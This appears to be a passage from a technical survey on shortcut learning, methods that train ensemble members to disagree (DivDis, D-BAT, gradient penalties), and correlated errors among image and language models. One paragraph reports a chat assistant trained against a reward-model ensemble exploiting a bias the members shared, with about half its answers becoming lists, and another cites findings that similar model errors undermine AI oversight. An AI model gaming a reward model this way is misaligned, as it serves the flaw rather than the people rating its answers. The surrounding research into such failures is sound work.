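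Hidayat provides direct evidence that the same kind of ensemble can gain little on conflict inputs and much more on inputs where the familiar cue is missing. The claim that Hidayat's ensemble members shared the background cue is an inference from their accuracy, as is the claim that Wimmer and colleagues' members all relied on colour. The BERT experiments establish that different fine-tuning seeds can lead to different shortcuts, but whether this happens because the shortcuts were nearly tied remains untested.

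## Equally good predictors that random seeds miss

Agreement among ensemble members hides an ambiguity only if some other predictor does about equally well on held-out data. For the coloured digits, if one seed in a hundred produces a network that relies on shape, an ensemble of five has a 4.9% chance of including one, and it would need 299 members for a 95% chance.

This matters most for a system that asks a person only when its members disagree. The 4.9% applies to the ensemble as a whole, not to each input, so if none of the five members relies on shape, the system labels every green 3 "high" without asking. If it instead asked about a random 4.9% of conflict inputs, it would have a 99.3% chance of asking at least once in the first hundred.

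Adding members doesn't fully solve the problem. An ensemble of 299 would contain about three shape-reliant networks, so two randomly chosen members would disagree on a green 3 only 2% of the time. If every member were fully confident, the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits. An engineer could have the system ask a person whenever even one member disagrees, but the person would get many pointless questions, because a slightly smudged digit that each member has a 1% chance of mislabeling would produce the same pattern.

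Failing to find a rare kind of network is also weak evidence that it doesn't exist. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) made images from four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a small photograph. In training, every tile matched the label. They trained 32 networks in the ordinary way, repeated this five times, and found that all 160 networks used only the handwritten digit. At the 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with an exception rate of up to 1.9%. Searching directly for the other predictors is more efficient than training networks with new random seeds until one of them uses a different tile.

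### Training networks to disagree

One way to search is to train several predictors together and penalise them for giving related answers. Lee, Yao and Finn (2023), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version DivDis. It uses one network with several output layers, or heads, that share all the earlier layers. Every head learns to predict the training labels. The heads also receive unlabelled inputs from the situation in which people will use the model, and training pushes their predictions on those inputs towards statistical independence. For two heads, the loss is

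(cross-entropy of both heads) + λ₁ · I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂) + λ₂ · (penalty for lopsided predictions).

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. I is again mutual information, but it now measures how much information one head's predictions give about the other's across the whole unlabelled set. The last term stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled input the same label.

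Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of red low, red high, green low and green high digits. The mutual information between the two heads' answers is 1 bit if both rely on colour, because each answer determines the other, and 0 bits if one relies on colour and the other on shape. It is also 1 bit if the heads always disagree, so the loss discourages a second head that still depends on colour but reverses the first head's answers on unlabelled data.

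To choose a head in the second stage, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the top-ranked ones. With two heads and two possible labels, each answer favours one head over the other. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments, though one was enough for images that joined a digit to a photograph.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first network normally. The second has to fit the same training data while contradicting the first on a set of unlabelled inputs, and any later network has to contradict all the earlier ones. For the second network, the loss is

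(error on the training data) + α · average of −log[p₁(low)·p₂(high) + p₁(high)·p₂(low)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for an unlabelled input. The bracket is the probability of getting two different labels if we draw one from each network. If both networks give the green 3 a 95% probability of being "high", the bracket is 0.095 and the penalty is 2.35. If the second network gives "low" 95% instead, the penalty falls to 0.10.

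Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Two binary cues always match the label in training, and the first network has learned one of them. If a second network minimises the loss, it uses only the other cue, provided the unlabelled data contain inputs on which the two cues predict different labels.

### Results when the shortcut is perfect

Both teams tested their methods on data in which a shortcut predicted every training label. One of Lee and colleagues' tests used photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, with every image of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water removed from the training set. Another used pairs of sentences in which words such as "never" always went with the label "contradiction". For these two tasks, the table gives accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and shortcut on which the model was least accurate. The other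 rows give accuracy on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

| Task | Ordinary training | Diversified training | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, worst group | 34.8% (ensemble of two) | 82.4% | DivDis |
| Sentence pairs, worst group | 22.8% (one network) | 71.5% | DivDis |
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 12.3% (one network) | 90.2% | D-BAT |
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% (one network) | 94.8% | D-BAT |
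| Digit joined to photograph | 50.0% (one network) | 73.3% | D-BAT |

Guessing would give 10% on the coloured digits, 33% on the sentence pairs and 50% on the rest. Only the first row includes an ordinary ensemble, because Pagliardini and colleagues left ensembles out, expecting them to fail on these tasks. For the birds, Lee and colleagues also applied the selection stage to the ordinary ensemble, and its worst-group accuracy rose only to 36.0%. The ensemble contained no good predictor to select, so most of the improvement must have come from training the heads to differ.

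The comparison shows that networks can fit the training labels with a cue that ordinarily trained networks don't use. It isn't a fair test of which method is better, because only the diversified networks received unlabelled inputs that combined the cues in new ways.

The unlabelled inputs needn't come from the test distribution. Pagliardini and colleagues repeated the experiments with unlabelled images of other objects, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks. Accuracy on the joined digits and clothing was still 89.0%, but on the joined digits and photographs it fell to 58.0%, not far above guessing.

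Gains were less consistent on natural data, where nobody had built in a second cue. Many chest X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain that doctors have inserted as treatment, and a network can learn to detect the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. D-BAT raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 51.1% on pictures of household objects in different styles, but from 80.3% to 93.1% on detecting tumours in tissue images from new hospitals.

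Random seeds can also miss predictors when no cue dominates. In a small experiment in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, three equally simple cues predicted the label. Separately trained networks all used a roughly equal mixture of the three, so an ensemble of them would have contained no predictor that relied on a single cue. The DivDis heads came much closer to using one cue each.

### Training networks to respond to different features

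DivDis and D-BAT compare predictions. Another approach compares input gradients, which record how strongly a network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Two networks whose gradients point the same way are responding to the same features. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* penalises this alignment on the training images. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) measures it as the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. In a linear model with one weight for shape and one for colour, the gradients are just the weights. A colour-only model (0, 1) and a shape-only model (1, 0) score 0, while a colour-only model and one that weights both equally (1, 1) score 0.5.

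The networks in *Predicting is not Understanding* could satisfy this penalty trivially by each relying on one or a few isolated pixels. There are many such patterns, and most have nothing to do with how real images vary. Two networks can have perpendicular gradients and still give the same answer for every natural image, because the gradients may differ only in directions along which natural images never change.

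To solve this, the researchers propose a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to the kinds of variation found in unlabelled images. They estimated that the four-tile images varied in about 24 independent ways. Training between 4 and 24 networks worked well, but the benefit disappeared beyond 24.

The table shows the accuracy of the best network in each collection when only one tile predicts the label. The second column shows the accuracy the same kind of network can reach when trained on images in which only that tile is informative.

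| Informative tile | Best achievable | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty only, 128 networks | Both penalties and fine-tuning, 8 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| House number | 92.4% | about 50% | 84.9% | 90.9% |
| Clothing | 80.8% | about 50% | 71.6% | 81.4% |
| Photograph | 68.6% | about 50% | 61.5% | 67.4% |

These figures describe what the search found, assuming that someone always picks the right network for the test. An engineer without labelled test images could not reliably choose that network to deploy.

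### A test for shared bias

When every seed fails in the same way, the variation that D'Amour and colleagues look for is missing, and the cause could be either the data or a bias that all the training runs share. A deliberate search can settle the question:

1. Train networks from many seeds and confirm that they all fail the same stress test.
2. Look for another predictor with the same architecture that passes the test, using whatever extra data or penalties help.
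3. Compare the two kinds of predictor on held-out data from the original training distribution.

If a search finds a network that avoids the shortcut and is as accurate as the networks trained from random seeds, the data alone did not cause the failure. The data and architecture allowed a predictor that avoids the shortcut, but with every seed the training recipe produced one that relies on it. The search can use extra information because it only has to show that such a predictor exists. "Equally accurate" needs a stated tolerance. If two networks are each 99% accurate on 10,000 held-out images, differences smaller than about 0.3 points could easily be chance.

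The four-tile images show why the comparison on held-out data matters. A network that relies only on the photograph can reach 68.6% accuracy, against 99.9% for one that relies on the handwritten digit, so it falls far outside any reasonable near-optimal set. All the seeds chose the digit, but the digit was also a much better predictor for networks of this kind, so their shared preference could be partly structural. The researchers describe the four tiles as equally valid ways to solve the task, which is true of the labels but not of what these small networks can learn from raw pixels. Accuracy was higher with features from a larger pretrained network. Whether a failure counts as structural therefore depends on the type of model as well as the data.

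Other experiments give clearer examples of equally good predictors that random seeds miss. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest coordinate from their synthetic data, the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the remaining ones. Scimeca and colleagues built networks that relied on shape and fitted every image in a set on which ordinary training always produced networks that relied on colour. On the images that join digits and clothing, D-BAT came close, producing a network that was 94.8% accurate when the digit was uninformative.

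The tumour images are the best natural example. Earlier researchers had trained ten networks on them from different seeds and found that accuracy at new hospitals varied widely, so changing the seed had already exposed the ambiguity. *Predicting is not Understanding* took one of those networks, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer. Ordinary training gave almost the same classifier from every seed, as expected when the retrained part is linear. With the independence penalty, accuracy at new hospitals spread both above and below the original level, and a classifier's accuracy at the familiar hospitals didn't predict its accuracy at the new ones. The frozen features could evidently support several classifiers that couldn't be ranked using data from the familiar hospitals.

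A failed search is much less informative than a successful one. On the four-tile images, one version of the gradient penalty reached only 58.1% on the house numbers with 1,024 networks, while the second penalty reached 90.9% with eight. The first result alone might have led someone to conclude, wrongly, that the networks couldn't learn that tile.

### Dependence on the unlabelled data

How well DivDis and D-BAT work depends heavily on which unlabelled inputs an engineer supplies. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an unlabelled set by its spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the shortcut gives the correct label. For the coloured digits, a set of only conflict inputs has a ratio of 0, and one that mixes colours and shapes freely has a ratio of 0.5.

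D-BAT and DivDis need different proportions of conflict inputs. If the set contains only conflict inputs, a colour-reliant network and a shape-reliant one disagree on every input. D-BAT rewards this, but DivDis penalises the pair we want because their predictions have 1 bit of mutual information. If the set is freely mixed, the two networks' predictions are statistically independent, which suits DivDis. But D-BAT then pushes the second network to disagree with the first on the red 3 as well, where colour and shape both correctly indicate "low".

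Benoit and colleagues proved this pattern for a simple two-dimensional problem, using a version of DivDis that trains its predictors in sequence. They then found the same pattern in images that joined digits to photographs. Accuracy dropped by up to 30 points as the ratio moved away from the value that worked best for a method, and neither changing the penalty weight nor adding networks recovered the lost accuracy. An engineer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't work out the ratio in advance.

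Researchers can also generate the inputs instead of collecting them. In 2023, Scimeca and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create images that combined cues in ways absent from the training data. They found that training ensemble members to disagree on those images reduced reliance on the main shortcut without extra labels. The approach still requires the generator to separate cues that always appeared together in its training images.

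A poor choice of unlabelled data can even create a new shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails if a network can distinguish the unlabelled images from the training images more easily than it can learn another cue. Suppose the unlabelled digits are blurred. The second network could classify sharp images by colour and reverse its answer on blurred ones. It would then fit the training data and disagree with the first network on the unlabelled digits, as the loss requires, without learning anything about shape.

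The same concern applies to *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which trains several heads to classify clear satellite and aerial images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones. Each image has a 30% chance of being blurred during training. This training could help the system recognise unfamiliar images, which is its purpose. But the heads might disagree simply because they detect the blur, in which case their disagreement would not show that they had learned different cues.

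### Dependence on the architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues also tested DivDis and D-BAT with a range of architectures and pretraining methods. The second-best combination was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best, and no combination was best on both of their datasets. ImageNet accuracy was not a reliable guide either, as the model with the highest ImageNet score did badly in every case.

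A further experiment kept the training data fixed and ran D-BAT with two unlabelled sets. In the training photographs, three rules gave the same label: the intended rule, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn, and one that a ResNet18 tends to learn. With the first unlabelled set, the fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and the ResNet18 only 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. With the second, they reached 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT worked only when the unlabelled images contradicted the shortcut that the first network had learned.

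Requiring predictors to disagree does little to ensure that one of them is right, even if many are trained. There are over a million ways to assign two labels to 20 inputs, and a flexible network can fit the training data while producing any of them. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n unlabelled inputs, there can be 2n − 1 predictors that all differ from each other on at least half of the inputs, with none doing better than chance. For example, suppose n = 2 and the correct label for both digits is "low". Three predictors answer "high, high", "high, low" and "low, high". Each pair differs on at least one digit, but no predictor gets more than one right.

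The experiments fit this result. With the second-best model for each method, D-BAT scored 57.1% on the fully correlated bird images whether it trained two networks or five, while DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%.

When these methods succeed with only two predictors, it is probably because the second is still biased towards simple functions. Once the penalty rules out colour, ordinary training finds the next simplest rule that works. Pagliardini and colleagues say they hope the best hypothesis is among the few simplest, and they don't claim to have removed simplicity bias. Both methods could still miss a cue that is much harder to learn.

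A system that asks a person whenever diversified networks disagree therefore has the opposite problem from an ordinary ensemble. The networks can disagree because they were trained to, even where every sensible reading of the data gives the same answer. High accuracy on held-out data can't rule this out, so someone has to check that each predictor relies on something meaningful. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this with images that highlight the region each head used, which show whether it used the digit or the photograph.

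### Diversity in larger networks

Training members to disagree can also harm an ensemble. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe et al., 2023) reported that encouraging diverse predictions helped ensembles of small networks but harmed those of large ones. Accurate networks cannot disagree much on ordinary data without making more mistakes. DivDis and D-BAT reduce this conflict by encouraging disagreement on separate inputs. In one test on five classes of CIFAR-10, D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 92% for standard ensembles.

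In 2026, Yunis tested whether diversification can work without unlabelled data. Yunis trained a network on the joined digits and photographs, identified the three most prominent directions in each of its weight matrices, and prevented the next network from using them. Each round blocked more directions. The first networks relied entirely on the digit. In later rounds, swapping the photograph for one from the other class produced error rates above 70%, so those networks relied heavily on the photograph. The experiment shows that blocking simple features can lead networks to use a complex one. However, the later networks also made more errors on ordinary held-out images, so they were not equally good predictors and don't pass the test for shared bias.

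The blocking method barely helped with larger image networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten on small ImageNet pictures and tested how useful their internal features were for classifying CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy was 29.8% with ordinary seeds and 30.4% with the blocking method. Yunis suspects that the networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form. Directly penalising similarity between the members' internal representations worked better, giving 35.7%.

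With small language models, none of the diversity methods Yunis tried clearly beat ordinary seeds. The models were trained on simple stories and tested on Simple English Wikipedia. The ensemble of ordinary seeds had a loss of 7.68, and the alternatives ranged from 7.65 to 7.72. A penalty for similar internal representations did make the representations differ, but the gradients of the models' prediction loss remained similar. Yunis concludes that training satisfied the penalty without much changing how the models behaved. These tests measured overall performance on unfamiliar text, not reliance on a known shortcut, so there could still be a cue that the models missed.

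Even after a search finds several equally good predictors, we still have to choose between them. One option is to compare data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and keep the cues whose link to the label is stable. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that this can fail even with unlimited data if the shortcut doesn't vary between environments in a way that distinguishes it from the intended cue. For example, if low digits were red and high digits were green in every environment, adding more environments would not help. Choosing correctly would then require information from outside those datasets, such as a person's label for a green 3.

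## Whether different architectures, data or pretraining make errors independent

If different random seeds don't give an ensemble enough variety, an engineer could combine a convolutional network with a transformer, networks trained on different collections of images, or language models from different companies. These larger differences make errors less correlated, but still far from independent. Agreement among the models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if they failed for unrelated reasons.

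### Image networks trained in different ways

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image models. They paired a ResNet-50 with models that differed from it in seed, in settings such as the learning rate, in architecture, in training objective or in training data. The main comparison included only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy could not explain the results. For each pair, they measured the share of images that exactly one model labelled correctly. If the models' errors were independent, that share would be about 37%.

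| Model paired with ResNet-50 | Exactly one model correct | Share of the level for unrelated errors | Accuracy of the pair together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with a new seed | 8.5% | 23% | 77.3% |
| SimCLR (learns from ImageNet photographs without labels, then fine-tuned) | 12.8% | 35% | 78.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 14.7% | 40% | 78.9% |
| CLIP-S (learns from web images and their captions) | 16.9% | 46% | 80.4% |
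| ALIGN (also learns from captions, with no training on ImageNet labels) | 23.0% | 63% | 83.4% |

Changing the architecture or the objective made errors somewhat more independent, and changing the objective and the data together helped most. Training on ImageNet labels also seems to make models more alike. Training a final classifier for ALIGN on those labels raised its accuracy to 84.7% but lowered its error independence from 63% to 53% of the level expected for unrelated errors.

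Even ResNet-50 and the original ALIGN shared errors on about an eighth of the images, roughly twice as many as if their errors were independent. Images that are hard for any model could explain the excess.

Two findings are good evidence that the models had learned partly different features. CLIP-S did better on human-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pooled the internal features of two models and trained a classifier on the least redundant ones. The classifier needed 2,304 features to reach 76% accuracy when the models differed only in seed, and 512 when they were trained on different data.

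However, models with different features could still share a shortcut that doesn't show up in tests on ordinary photographs. Changing the architecture alone may not remove it, since all three architectures that Scimeca and colleagues tested relied mainly on colour. A large pretraining dataset doesn't help either if all members start from the same pretrained weights, as the low disagreement between BiT networks showed.

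*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that separate pretraining runs help more than separate fine-tuning runs in ensembles of reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. The researchers used each kind of ensemble to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences rated the chosen summary above one from the original language model 90% of the time with five pretraining seeds, 87.3% with five fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single reward model. But some errors affected every member. When the researchers trained a chat assistant against the ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, although lists made up only 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members to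 an ensemble averages out independent errors but not any bias that the members share.

### Language models from different companies

Language models can share errors by failing on the same questions or by giving the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by HuggingFace and one by Stanford (Helm). They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs, and measured how the models' deviations from human ratings correlated.

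| | HuggingFace | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% | – |
| Same wrong answer if models chose at random | 12.7% | 33.3% | – |
| Effect of sharing a developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Effect of sharing an architecture | +7.6 points | – | – |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

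The effects come from a regression that includes all the factors together, so they don't establish causes. On Helm, agreement on errors was much more strongly associated with the models' accuracy than with whether they shared a developer. An engineer who replaced one of two models from the same company with an equally accurate model from another would expect agreement on errors to fall by only about two points.

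Models from different companies aren't necessarily different models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They measured similarity by extending error consistency, a chance-adjusted comparison of mistakes, to the probabilities a model gives each option.

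Forecasting questions seem to show even stronger correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and removing questions whose answers they had probably seen in training made little difference.

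These figures are less striking than they look. Spiro defines an error as

error = forecast − outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Every model's error on a question contains the same outcome, which can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, and half of the questions resolve as "yes". The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

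(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

The three models were much more accurate than random guessing, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them. It still shows that errors can be highly correlated without a shared misconception. The résumé ratings have the same weakness, because an odd human rating affects every model's error. In Spiro's results, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

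*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. How surprising this is depends on how it was calculated. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model failed would count as 100%, and two failing models that chose at random among the three wrong options would average 67%.

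A majority vote of the 15 models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the average model scored about 0.75, so the vote was still clearly better than picking a model at random. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 0.98.

At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. But if all 15 had guessed at random, at least one would still have been right on about 98.7% of them (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

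### Error rates, correlation and failing together

Lower correlation between models doesn't necessarily mean many fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. They call it false agreement when both models accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

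false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%, of false claims. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the total overlap to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

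Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen, on five datasets. They judged each claim with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A more accurate second model would therefore often be a better check on the first than one from a different family.

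The same study offers a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The researchers gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of false agreements on text answers, depending on the dataset.

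The check can't detect consistent errors, which a shared shortcut could easily produce. For example, two colour-reliant networks would accept that the green 3 is "high" and reject that it is "low", so their answers would be consistent.

Error correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions, A to D, wrong. If they miss A and B, A and C, and A and D respectively, each pair shares one error, as expected if their errors were independent, but all three fail on A. If they instead miss A and B, A and C, and B and C, each pair still shares one error, but the three never all fail on the same question.

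Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this joint failure directly for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed version predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%.

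If every model gets a question wrong, neither voting nor choosing one model's answer can produce the right one. Disagreement could still serve as a warning, because the models can all be wrong in different ways. How often every model fails also depends on the format of the questions. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%. One likely reason is that the models could no longer be right by a lucky guess.

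### Why the errors overlap

Correlated errors alone do not show that models share a shortcut. They could result from a shared simplicity bias, flawed answer keys, plausible wrong options, overlapping training data or convergence on real structure.

When an answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked as making the same error. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of four-option questions, and the models otherwise make independent mistakes and choose among the wrong options at random. Two models with a true error rate of 10% would give the same answer on 78% of the questions marked wrong for both. For two models with a true error rate of 40%, the figure would be 37%. Flawed keys could therefore make more accurate models appear to have more similar errors, which is the pattern that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. The calculation shows only that this is possible,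 because the key's error rate and the models' independence are assumptions, not findings from their data.

Flawed answer keys probably explain little of the models' shared error in the Colombian benchmark. Legal experts reviewed the questions, and Manrique and colleagues later found one with a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)". Other problems were more common among the hardest questions. Of the five questions that every model failed, one depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none".

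Those last two questions suggest a possible shortcut of choosing a specific, plausible option. This would work on most multiple-choice questions but fail when the answer is "none of the above". Two questions are too few to establish it, but researchers could test it by rewriting ordinary questions so that "none of the above" becomes correct.

Wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If each model that answered wrongly independently chose the most tempting of three wrong options 75% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two, two models would choose the same one 59% of the time, close to the 60% on Helm. A tempting option may be nearly right, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models might prefer such options. Comparing the models' wrong answers with people's would show how much of the agreement comes from the questions.

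The order of the options can also matter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models beyond differences in overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letters when Ali reordered the options. This pattern depended mostly on one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain the agreement among hundreds of models.

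Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of shared errors because most language models learn from much of the same web text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training collections contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four language models misjudged the properties of 300 writing systems in nearly the same directions, and attributes this to shared web text. Spiro also suggests overlapping data, along with similar architectures and training from human feedback. None of these studies varied the training data to test the explanation.

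The image experiments of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues come closer to a test, although the models trained on the most unusual data also had a different objective. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text classifiers. In one dataset, two generative language models both misclassified, on average, 52% of the documents that at least one of them misclassified. A smaller model of another type, fine-tuned on labelled examples of the task, made different errors. The study suggests that this model relied more on those examples and less on prior assumptions. Here too, the models differed in both architecture and training.

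Models may also become alike because they learn the same facts about the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two models, they found the inputs that each model represents as most similar to a given input, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models were also more similar to image models, although the overlap reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

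Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and simplicity bias steers models towards the same simple solutions. In their account, simplicity bias helps because the simple solution that fits many tasks is supposed to describe reality. They limit their argument to models that perform well on many tasks and accept that shortcuts may suit specialised systems. The networks trained on coloured digits have only one task, so their convergence is not evidence that they have learned anything real.

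Later work disputes how far the convergence extends. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for statistical reasons. After a correction, larger models still agreed more about which inputs are close neighbours, but the upward trend in most measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction itself may have removed the trend, so they consider the question open.

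Similar representations don't necessarily lead to similar mistakes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of representational similarity, poorly predicted which image models shared errors. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored higher on CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from architecture. Convergence on reality can't fully explain shared errors either, because models that described the world more accurately should make fewer errors. It could explain why the remaining errors are alike if they are near misses or faults in the answer key.

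Of the possible explanations, shared simplicity bias would most directly extend the results on coloured digits to models from different companies. Overlapping training data could also contribute, by supplying a misleading cue that simplicity bias leads every model to use. But none of these language-model studies tested which cues the models used. Testing this would require giving conflict inputs, such as the sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues used to expose reliance on word overlap, to models with different architectures, training data and developers. If the models followed the same misleading cue on those inputs and could answer correctly when it was absent, a shared shortcut would explain their errors much better than a difficult question or a flawed answer key.
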